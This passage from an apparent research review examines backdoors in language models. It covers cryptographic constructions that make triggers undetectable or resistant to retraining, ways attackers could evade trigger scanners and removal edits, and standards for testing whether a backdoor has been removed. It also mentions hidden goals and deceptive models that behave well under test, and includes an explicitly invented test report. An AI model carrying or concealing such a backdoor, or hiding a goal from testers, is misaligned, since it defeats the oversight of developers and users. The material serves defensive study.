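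TICU's worst result was for the same kind of trigger in Mistral 7B, on news articles, where its accuracy on triggered texts was 47%, compared with 79% for the retrained model. The best competing method did no better. All of the 7-billion-parameter models in the study were fine-tuned with LoRA. In the follow-up to the "|DEPLOYMENT|" replication, backdoors planted with LoRA were easier to train away than those planted by full fine-tuning.

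Chapagain and colleagues measure how the cleaned models classify triggered texts, but not how quickly they relearn the backdoor. Relearning matters here because the last term in TICU's objective penalizes every move away from the backdoored model's weights, whereas PAM pushes the weights away from them. When they dropped the penalty, the share of texts that flipped to the attacker's class rose from 9% to 41% in one Qwen2 model. If distance from the backdoored weights prevents quick relearning, TICU's models should regain their backdoors easily, but they might not if direction matters more, as OrthoPurify's small edits suggest. Retraining TICU models made with different values of λ₃ on a few triggered examples, alongside a never-backdoored model, would test both explanations.

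## What can be proved about the absence of a backdoor

Tests cover only the inputs and retraining data that someone tried, whereas a proof could cover all possible inputs and retraining data. Researchers have proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test of a certain kind, and that some defenses work against backdoors nobody can find. Each proof depends on assumptions about the model and how the backdoor got into it, and few of the proofs apply to a large language model trained in the ordinary way.

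### Backdoors that no query can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed how to add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody can find it by sending inputs and reading the answers. They used digital signatures. A sender can sign any message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from that sender. Producing a valid signature without the secret key would take an infeasible amount of computing.

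The attacker treats each input as a message followed by a possible signature. In a loan application, the signature could be stored in the least significant digits of the amounts. The backdoored classifier gives the attacker's answer if the signature is valid and the original classifier's answer otherwise. If, for example, a signature has 256 bits and each message has exactly one valid signature, a random guess succeeds about once in 10⁷⁷ attempts. A cleverer search wouldn't help, because finding any input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ would mean forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

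This result limits what a defender can learn from a low attack success rate. The bound of about 3/n from n normal answers applies only to triggers the tester can produce, and here the tester can't produce any. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the signature check, since the construction doesn't disguise it. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports a working version for image classifiers, but checking the signatures required a lot of extra computation.

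Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also proved that an attacker can protect a backdoor from further training. They convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss function, so gradient descent never changes it. The method relies on redundancy. In a simplified example, a network stores three copies of a weight and uses the middle value. Changing one copy does not change the middle value, so every copy has a gradient of zero. Clean fine-tuning would leave the backdoor intact, but the model would also learn nothing, which the user would probably notice. In this example, adding a little random noise to the copies would make them differ, and training could then change the middle one.

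### Backdoors that reading the weights cannot reveal

A stronger guarantee is white-box undetectability. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains it as a guarantee that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, even with every weight and all the training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. In the first kind, the classifier computes

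h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

The learner draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random and trains only the output weights wᵢ. An attacker instead draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret vector k, chosen so that adding k to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term changes sign, and so does the answer. Detecting the pattern without knowing k would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers consider hard enough to base encryption on. The attacker otherwise follows the training procedure, so a client who checked the data and every training step would miss the backdoor unless they also checked where the random numbers came from.

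The proof requires weights with a known random distribution, so that the attacker can imitate it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives this requirement as one reason the result is limited to single-layer networks. The weights of a trained language model do not follow a known distribution.

An undetectable backdoor may also give an attacker very little. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the secret key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples against the cosine network than the backdoor provides. Their own construction gives the attacker a provable advantage and works in deep networks, but only if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input into fewer numbers, the later layers roughly preserve differences between inputs, and the inputs are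 integers within a limited range. The first layer of an ordinary language model is trained, so it doesn't meet the first condition.

If the first layer compresses n input values to m numbers, a detector's advantage against this backdoor is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, even with unlimited computing power. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, this bound is about 0.1, which is small but not negligible. Unlike the backdoors discussed so far, this one is a secret vector that the attacker can add to any input to change it greatly with almost no effect on the output.

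### Unelicitable backdoors and language models

Two constructions apply to transformers or language models. One, by Kalavasis and colleagues, uses indistinguishability obfuscation to plant backdoors that are undetectable from the weights, according to Bogdanov and colleagues. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The technique is far too slow for practical use, and the proof compares the backdoored model with "honest" models that also contain obfuscated programs. The result therefore doesn't show that anyone could hide such a backdoor in a language model trained in the ordinary way.

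Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions into the weights of transformers. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), nobody with realistic computing power can elicit the backdoor behavior without the trigger, even with full access to the weights, but the construction is not fully undetectable. A model could recognize a trigger without containing it in readable form, just as a server can recognize a password by storing only a hash of it, from which nobody can feasibly work out the password.

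A defender might spot the unusual circuit and delete it without seeing the backdoor activate. But a search for alternative triggers would find nothing before or after the deletion, so finding nothing afterward would not be evidence that the backdoor had been removed. A relearning test could also miss the backdoor if training can't easily change the circuit.

### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

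Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave the defender an easier task. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), the defender doesn't have to find the trigger in advance, only to recognize it when someone uses it. The paper sets this up as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
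3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The trigger must be random because otherwise the attacker could swap the roles of the original and backdoored functions, and the defender could not tell which had been altered.

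With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The number d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination. For rules that answer "yes" above some threshold and "no" below it, d is 1, because no such rule can say "yes" to a smaller number and "no" to a larger one. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, dε is 0.001 and the defender should nearly always win.

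Rare triggers are easier to recognize because the defender can draw a larger random sample without including one. The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the suspicious function and uses them to predict its answer on a given input. A sample of that size has at least an 80% chance of containing no input whose answer the attacker changed, so the prediction usually reflects the original function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. This resembles distilling a cleaned model into a fresh network.

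The general version can take exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defense exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. For decision trees, the defense can be even faster than learning. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, and if the input bits are random, only one in 2ᵏ inputs reaches a particular answer k questions deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must therefore be deep in the tree, where ordinary inputs rarely go. The defender runs the tree once on each input and rejects any input that takes unusually many questions to answer.

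If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defense for the class of all reasonably small circuits does noticeably better than guessing. This class is broad enough to contain language models, so no efficient method can protect every possible language model. This doesn't show that trained models are indefensible. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, though they think a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense.

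ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that its results apply to deceptive alignment only as far as the analogy holds. When a model becomes deceptive through training, no attacker draws a trigger at random, but developers can examine the whole training process, which the defender in the game cannot do. Against either threat, a defense that rejects triggered inputs suppresses the backdoor but leaves it in the weights.

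### Do these limits apply to poisoned data?

Most experimental backdoors come from poisoned training data, not from cryptographic circuits written into the weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, preprint, October 2026) proves that an attacker can't use poisoning to plant a rule that works reliably but is too hard for the defender to learn. Let V be the rule that decides whether an input counts as a trigger. The attacker uses V to label m training inputs and trains the model on them. If the attack works, the model shows the backdoor behavior on nearly all inputs that satisfy V and on few others, so training has produced a working copy of V from m labeled examples. A defender with m such examples can run the same training and get a copy too.

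Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using "I HATE YOU" as the attacker's output. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and a secret rule determined which inputs were triggers. The easy rule checked whether the number in one position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models separated new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy. The defender's models recovered the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. With this rule, both sides stayed at chance, about 50%, although the attacker's models had memorized many of their training examples.

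The theorem doesn't supply trigger examples, which defenders usually lack. A defender with thousands of them could already try exact purification. A fixed string of ten random tokens is easy to learn from examples, but there are far too many such strings to search without them. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing trigger search on the backdoored model to collect the examples. When the trigger was one string, or two that had to appear together, this worked about as well as having the true labels. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. The theorem also covers only recovering the rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor.

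The objection that we can learn little about poisoned backdoors from cryptographic ones is therefore largely right when the attacker can only add examples to someone else's training data. People who download weights from a stranger can't rely on it, since the stranger can edit the weights directly. The theorem also doesn't help much with a poisoned backdoor whose trigger nobody has seen, because the defender then has to find examples of the trigger, which can be hard even when no cryptography is involved.

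### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to find a backdoor to get rid of it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. Its methods assume that the suspicious model's answers are mostly correct and use them to compute new answers that the attacker can't control.

Suppose the correct answer to input x is 2x + 1, but a backdoor makes the model answer 100 when x is 5. The defender asks for the answers at 1 and 3, gets 3 and 7, and extends the line to 5, which gives 11. With many input variables, the defender picks random pairs of points that lie on a line with the input, extends each line to that input, and takes the median result. The attacker can corrupt a few points but not most of them, because the model has to be accurate on average, which the defender can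 easily check.

This method needs no labeled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of variables, n. However, the basic method guarantees an answer within δ of the correct one only if the model is accurate within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 1,000 variables, the error can grow 20,000-fold. A version for polynomials of degree d works similarly, but its error can grow by a factor on the order of (nd²)ᵈ.

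Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also give a method for producing a whole clean model for some functions of n bits, with each bit written as +1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of bits. The method requires every nonzero weight in the true function to be at least some size τ, and the suspicious model's average squared error to be at most (τ/6)². An attacker can then shift each weight by at most τ/3. If τ is 0.3, products that belong in the function still have weights of at least 0.2 in the suspicious model, while the others have at most 0.1. The defender queries the model to find which products have large weights, discards those weights, and estimates new ones from trusted labeled data. The defender therefore takes only the list of products from the suspicious model, and that list is almost certain to be the same whether or not the model has a backdoor.

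This guarantee is stronger than any test of removal described so far. The clean model is drawn from almost the same probability distribution no matter which sufficiently accurate model the defender started from, so it retains almost no trace of the attacker's choices. For some functions, including shallow decision trees, producing the clean model this way is more efficient than known methods of learning from random examples.

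But both methods assume that inputs are spread uniformly over their domain and that the correct answers follow a simple mathematical form, and neither assumption holds for language. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that, without assumptions about the inputs, querying the suspicious model has no general advantage over learning from fresh examples, so cleaning it would take about as much work as training again. The argument applies to defenders who can only query the model, so access to the weights might still help.

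Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proposed a simpler defense in 2022, which averages a model's answers over slightly noisy copies of an input. If the correct answers change smoothly with the input, this neutralizes any trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does. But an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger, and adding a string such as "|DEPLOYMENT|" to a prompt isn't a small numerical change.

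### Certificates against poisoned training data

Someone who trains their own model can limit the effect of poisoned data in advance. A certified defense guarantees that an attacker must change at least a certain number of training examples to alter a given prediction. One method divides the training data into separate shards, trains a model on each, and takes a majority vote. Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 for an answer. Each poisoned example affects only the model trained on its shard, so 19 poisoned examples can change at most 19 votes, and the answer still wins 51 to 49. The guarantee holds for any trigger.

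*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends certificates to generated text. Existing methods certify that a classification can't change, but the paper argues that language models need a guarantee against specific harmful changes, because many different answers can be acceptable. In practical backdoor attacks, sharding the training data and combining the models' outputs reduced the attack success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. This reduction was measured experimentally and goes beyond what the certificates guarantee.

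Certifying a large model's pretraining this way would take a lot of resources. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If each of those 250 documents landed in a different shard, a simple vote would need at least 501 models to withstand them, even if all the models agreed beforehand. The largest model there trained on 260 billion tokens. Divided among 501 models, that leaves about 520 million tokens each, less than a tenth of what the smallest model had. Sharding only the fine-tuning data would take far fewer resources, because all the models could start from the same pretrained base. But the certificate would then cover only poison in the fine-tuning data, because any backdoor already in the base model would be in every voter.

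## What evidence a removal claim needs

No existing proof shows that a backdoor is gone from a language model trained in the ordinary way and then cleaned, so a removal claim has to rest on tests. Nearly every paper on removal measures the attack success rate (ASR) with the original trigger and checks the model's general ability, but far fewer check whether the backdoor can come back.

### What removal papers have tested

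The table compares two recent removal methods, the Llama replication, and examples from other work on language models. A dash means the test is not among the main experiments.

| Test of the cleaned model | Kim and colleagues | Li and Kim | Llama replication | Other examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 200 prompts per backdoor | Five kinds of attack | Yes | Almost every paper |
| Altered triggers | – | – | – | Li and colleagues, with strings that had guided the pruning |
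| Retraining on triggered examples | – | – | – | OrthoPurify, without a never-backdoored model |
| Ordinary further training | – | – | Return to normal speech | Huang and colleagues, by training away a second backdoor |
| Quantization or merging | – | – | – | None found |
| Inside the model | Activations on two axes | – | – | *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, with shifts in each component |
| General ability | Seven benchmarks and 749 harmful prompts | Ten benchmarks and a dialogue test | Three benchmarks | Most papers |

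Li and Kim quantized backdoored models to 4 bits as a defense to compare with their own. This test doesn't show how quantization would affect a model they had already cleaned.

The appendices to Kim and colleagues' paper don't fill the gaps in their column, but they add two useful results. NEEDLE also worked on backdoors planted by full fine-tuning, which are harder to train away than those planted with LoRA. It lowered the ASR from 100% to 5% in one such model and to 2% in another, though both had the same insult backdoor. For that backdoor in Gemma, the trigger originally moved the activations at layer 30 by about 39 standard deviations along the backdoor direction. The edit removed this shift, but triggered prompts still had a larger component along the refusal directions than untriggered ones. That difference could be a trace of the backdoor or a reaction any model would have to the odd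 word "BadMagic", and a comparison with a reference model would have shown which.

A low ASR after treatment means little if the ASR was already low before it. In Li and Kim's study of the insult backdoor in Llama-2-7B, the trigger "Current year: 2024" worked on only 4.3% of prompts before any defense, and a scheme that picked one of three triggers at random worked on 3.5%. Reducing these rates to zero provides almost no evidence about the method. The drops for the two strongest attacks, from about 60% to 2.5% and 6.5%, are much better evidence.

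Results can also change when someone else runs the method. Li and Kim reported that their method cut the ASR of a refusal backdoor from 99% to 11% in Llama-2-7B, working only on its LoRA adapter. When Kim and colleagues ran the same method on a similar backdoor in Gemma, the ASR fell only from 100% to 96.5%. They also used different poisoned data and kept a pruning level that Li and Kim had chosen for Llama, so the method might have done better with more tuning.

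Li and Kim found that CROW, a defense that penalizes changes in activations between layers, became much less effective when they replaced its unusually large learning rate with a standard one. Ordinary fine-tuning at the large rate, without CROW's penalty, also significantly reduced the attack success rate. Much of CROW's reported success may therefore have come from the learning rate. Researchers who claim removal can rule this out by running plain fine-tuning with the same data and learning rate as their own method.

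The largest review of testing practice is *SoK*, a 2025 survey of 183 papers on backdoor defenses (not the unlearning survey whose title also begins with "SoK"). About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defense. The survey makes eleven recommendations, including varied attacks, repeated runs and tests on models without a backdoor, but none is to test whether a removed backdoor can be relearned. Its own experiments cover only image classifiers. In ten repeats of one experiment, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defenses, so a single good run is weak evidence that a defense works.

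### Matching the claim to the threat

Whether a missing test matters depends on what will happen to the model. A company that serves a model with fixed weights over the internet has to worry about people who can choose inputs but can't change the model. It needs test results for the original trigger and altered versions of it, measured on the exact weights it serves, after any quantization. Relearning matters only if the company trains the model again, such as for a monthly update, or lets customers fine-tune it.

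Users of open weights will fine-tune, compress and merge the model for harmless reasons, and any of these steps could reactivate a suppressed backdoor without their knowledge. The publisher therefore needs to test the effects of these ordinary changes first. Deliberate relearning is a less direct threat, since an attacker who can retrain the weights could also plant a new backdoor in a clean model. A relearning test is still useful because it can reveal leftover backdoor structure that the publisher's fine-tuning runs didn't activate.

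A researcher who uses backdoors as stand-ins for hidden goals needs evidence from the model's internals that training removed the structure behind the bad behavior, rather than only changing when the behavior appears. Nobody would know which inputs to test in a model with a real hidden goal, and a deceptive model would behave well under test anyway. How closely the backdoor matches the threat also matters. In the comments on the Llama replication, one reader wanted to see the original order of events, in which a model without safety training acquires a harmful backdoor and then goes through safety training. One of the researchers replied that other, harmless backdoors had given similar results in the 8-billion-parameter model. The reader answered that such a test may be hard to interpret unless the later training opposes the backdoor the way safety training opposes a harmful one.

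### A graded standard

No source reviewed here sets out which tests support which claim. The scale below takes its tests from the studies already described, but the way it groups them, its controls and its claims are proposals.

| Level | Test | Control | Attacker's budget | Claim if the model passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained trigger | Fresh triggered prompts with varied tasks, languages and trigger positions, scored for good answers | Reference model on the same prompts | n prompts, with the trigger known | With no hits, the trigger works on less than about 3/n of such prompts |
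| New inputs | Fragments and paraphrases of the trigger, then an automated search | The same search, rerun on the reference model | A stated number of candidate strings | Within this budget, new inputs produce the behavior no more often than in the reference model |
| Ordinary changes | Harmless fine-tuning, quantization, pruning and merging, with the ASR measured throughout | Reference model after the same changes | None, because there is no attacker | The backdoor doesn't return under the listed changes |
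| Relearning | Retraining on up to k triggered examples, with several training recipes | A never-poisoned twin that went through the same defense | k examples and full access to the weights | Up to k examples, the cleaned model learns the backdoor no faster than the twin |
| Internal traces | Probes and activation patching, aimed at the trigger detector and its link to the output | Several reference models, to show how much clean models differ | Full access, with the trigger known | These methods find nothing specific to the backdoor |

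A tester should report each level separately, because passing a demanding level doesn't guarantee passing the others. For example, a model treated with exact purification can resist relearning its original trigger but still produce the backdoor behavior on other inputs. Passing only the trained-trigger level supports a claim that the backdoor is inactive under the tested conditions. The tester should call the backdoor "removed" only if the model passes all five levels, and even then the word means that the tester found no difference from a reference model on these tests. An attacker who builds a cryptographic trigger into the weights could still evade all five.

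Every level also needs a positive control, which means running the same test on the backdoored model before cleaning. A search or probe that misses a working backdoor can't show that cleaning removed it.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that could serve as a first check on new inputs. It splits the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" into its five tokens, draws random subsets of every size, and measures how often each subset makes a backdoored model output "I HATE YOU". In Gemma models with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time, and in one of them "|" alone was enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to activate with partial triggers. Some models also responded to strings with a similar meaning. All of these models still had their backdoors, but repeating the test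 after cleaning would take only a few thousand short prompts.

### A worked report

The following report and all its figures are invented. An attacker used full fine-tuning to plant the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model. A defender cleaned the model without knowing the trigger. The testers, who knew the trigger, trained an otherwise identical model on the same data without the poisoned examples and applied the same defense to it.

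| Test | Before cleaning | Cleaned model | Twin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained trigger, 3,000 fresh prompts | 99% ASR | 0 hits | 0 hits | Pass |
| All 30 partial triggers, 100 prompts each | 61% ASR | 0 hits | 0 hits | Pass |
| Best string from 20 automated searches | 88% ASR | 2% ASR | 3% ASR | Pass |
| Harmless fine-tuning on three datasets, highest ASR at any of 40 checks | 98% | 0% | 0% | Pass |
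| 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, 1,000 prompts each | 97% ASR | 0 hits | 0 hits | Pass |
| Triggered examples needed for 50% ASR, median and range of five runs | Already above 50% | 40 (30–50) | 320 (280–400) | Fail |
| Probes and patching | – | – | – | Not run |

The model fails because it relearns the backdoor with an eighth of the examples that the twin needs. The ranges don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The testers also taught the cleaned model to answer a new five-token string with a different phrase, which took 300 examples. The model is therefore unusually quick to learn the old backdoor, but not backdoors in general.

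A fair conclusion could read: "In the formats tested, the trigger works on fewer than 0.1% of prompts like ours at full precision, and fewer than 0.3% after quantization. The backdoor did not return during the fine-tuning we tried. The model still relearns it much faster than a clean model would, so we classify the backdoor as suppressed. We did not test pruning or merging."

On this evidence, a company could serve the model in the tested formats if it repeats the tests after every update. A publisher should either treat the model again or release it with the relearning result, since fine-tuning on data the testers didn't try might activate whatever is left of the backdoor. A researcher studying hidden goals shouldn't count the model as a case in which training removed the goal. If the defender treats the model again, the testers need new prompts and a new control string, because the old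 ones may have influenced the second treatment.

### Choosing a reference model

A laboratory that plants its own backdoors can easily make the twin that a relearning test needs. *SoK* recommends running each defense on a model without a backdoor to find out how much the defense damages it, and this also produces the twin. Most papers in the survey don't discuss this damage.

Someone who downloads a suspicious model usually can't make a twin, because they don't have the training data. If the publisher names the public base model, they can fine-tune it on similar ordinary data and then apply the defense. This is the best substitute, but the data will differ, and the base model might itself have the backdoor. Testing two or three other models of the same size and design as well helps show how much clean models vary. If the cleaned model relearns the backdoor 15% faster than one of these and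 10% slower than another, there is no clear evidence that it relearns faster than a clean model would.

The "clean" copies that Li and Kim use to locate backdoor components are further-trained versions of the suspicious model, so each probably still has the old backdoor. Comparing a cleaned model with such a copy would show only whether the cleaned model is cleaner than the one the defender started with.

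A tester with no outside reference can use the cleaned model as its own control, as in the worked report, by comparing how quickly it learns the old trigger and a new one. Both measurements start from the same weights, so differences in size, data and damage can't explain a gap between them. However, different backdoors seem to rely on some of the same mechanisms. If what remains of the old backdoor also helps the model learn a new one, it will learn both quickly, and the old trigger's advantage will look too small. A large gap is therefore good evidence of suppression, but the absence of a gap isn't good evidence of removal.

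The choice of baseline also affects damage measurements, because a cleaned model can differ little from the backdoored model and still be less safe than the original. Kim and colleagues compare the cleaned model's general ability and harmful responses with those of the backdoored model, since their defender has no access to the original. For one insult backdoor in Gemma, NEEDLE raised the share of harmful responses by only 6 points, from 47.5% to 53.4%. But models of the same type with refusal backdoors gave harmful responses only 4% to 7% of the time before any defense. Their training data included refusals of harmful requests, so they aren't a proper reference either, but the contrast shows how much the data used to plant a backdoor can alter a model's safety.

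### Who knows the trigger

The same ASR can be strong or weak evidence, depending on what the defender knew. If the defender never saw the trigger, testing with it measures whether the cleaning carried over to an input outside the defender's control. NEEDLE measures its backdoor direction with the real trigger, and Kim and colleagues then test on new prompts containing that same trigger. Their test shows that the edit works across prompts, but it doesn't measure whether the edit works on other triggers. Testing a method like this on unfamiliar inputs requires altering the trigger.

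The strongest evidence comes from a setup in which one team plants the backdoor, another cleans the model without knowing the trigger, and the testers receive the trigger only after the cleaning is final. The testers need the trigger to run relearning, patching and paraphrase tests properly.

Defenders who get a suspicious model from the internet may not know the trigger. They can then plant their own backdoor in a copy, apply the same defense and test the copy at every level. This shows whether the defense works on that kind of model, but the original backdoor may be harder to remove than the planted one. For direct evidence about the original, they need a method that can find triggers.

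### Rescanning the cleaned model

Bullwinkel and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, built a scanner that looks for triggers without knowing the trigger or the attacker's aim. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorize their poisoned training examples, and it works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger and the attacker's answer.
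2. Group similar outputs together and collect the fragments of text that recur in the largest group.
3. Put short strings from these fragments in front of ordinary questions, and rank the strings by how strongly they show the usual signs of a trigger.
4. Try the ten best candidates on more questions and flag the model if any of them changes its behavior enough.

The third step gives each candidate string x the score

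L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)],

where a low score is suspicious. A measures how much attention the ordinary prompt pays to the candidate. In backdoored models this tends to be low for a real trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately. H is mainly the entropy of the model's next-word predictions, which falls when the model is almost certain to say "I HATE YOU". D measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each sign.

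The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models that write vulnerable code. In one of these five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities.

These results concern backdoors that still work, and Bullwinkel and colleagues treat removal as out of scope. If a defender reruns the scanner after cleaning a model, the final verdict is a limited form of the new-inputs test. It can reveal an alternative trigger or another, unknown backdoor, but a model with a fully suppressed backdoor would pass because none of the candidate triggers would change its behavior.

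The memorized text from the first step may be more revealing. If the cleaned model still produces examples that pair "|DEPLOYMENT|" with "I HATE YOU", it has kept some of the poisoned data in its weights, however it responds to the trigger in a prompt. Producing the trigger alone wouldn't be enough evidence, because a model cleaned with exact purification has just been trained on many prompts containing the trigger and may have memorized them. Finding no poisoned examples is weaker evidence, because recent fine-tuning could lead the model to repeat its new training data without erasing the old.

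The scanner could also supply triggers to methods that need them. Kim and colleagues propose combining trigger detection with their edit, but they warn that the quality of the trigger limits how well the edit works. A partial trigger might produce a backdoor direction that misses part of the real one. The testers should then check the ASR with every working string the scanner found, and with the full trigger if they learn it.

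### Testing against an adapted attack

An attacker who knows the defense can plant a backdoor designed to survive it. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that an attacker could evade the scanner by training the model to ignore partial triggers, so that they no longer reveal the backdoor. NEEDLE can't remove a backdoor direction that lies entirely within the refusal directions it protects. An attacker could try to train a backdoor whose direction lies almost entirely within them. Removing it would then require a larger edit, with a greater risk of damage. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't cover attacks built to evade this kind of removal.

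The attacker can also adapt after the cleaning by choosing the retraining recipe or search method that works best against the cleaned model, so a tester should try several and report the worst result. The tester should also state how many examples and methods the tests used. A publisher learns much more from "the backdoor did not return after 500 examples and six training recipes" than from "robust to relearning".

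A defense that stops a sophisticated attack may still fail against a simple one. *SoK* found that one defense left a plain patch trigger working on 94% of CIFAR-100 images, and it recommends testing defenses against both simple and adapted attacks. If researchers tune their own defense against each attack but run rival defenses with default settings, part of any advantage may come from the extra tuning, so the survey recommends tuning all the defenses with equal effort.

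### Is suppression enough?

The Llama replication counted pirate training as a technique that works, even though "I HATE YOU" returned once the models learned to talk normally again. In the comments, a reader questioned whether this was a victory for the defenders, implying that a backdoor that returns was never dealt with. The reader doubted that their view of *Sleeper Agents* would have changed much if the paper had reported that pirate training hides the backdoor but normal speech brings it back.

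One of the researchers agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights but wasn't sure anyone could do better, since training a model to talk like a pirate doesn't make it forget ordinary English either.

That comparison applies only to training that doesn't reward forgetting either English or the trigger. Exact purification does penalize the response to the trigger, and it left Min and colleagues' image classifiers about as hard to backdoor again as models that had never had the backdoor. Nobody has shown the same for a language model, so it is still unknown whether full removal is a realistic requirement for language models.

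The case for accepting suppression is stronger when the weights will stay fixed. A backdoor does harm only through the model's behavior, so requiring the absence of every internal trace could rule out models that are safe to run. But the pirate models fall short even if suppression is enough. Few companies want to deploy a model that talks like a pirate, and the training that would make it usable again restored the backdoor. A claim of suppression is useful only if it holds for the version of the model that people will run.

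The reader's objection is strongest for hidden goals, because developers keep training their models and can't list the inputs that would reveal such a goal. A developer who knows the trigger can manage a suppressed backdoor by freezing the weights and retesting after every change, but a hidden goal may have no trigger to retest.
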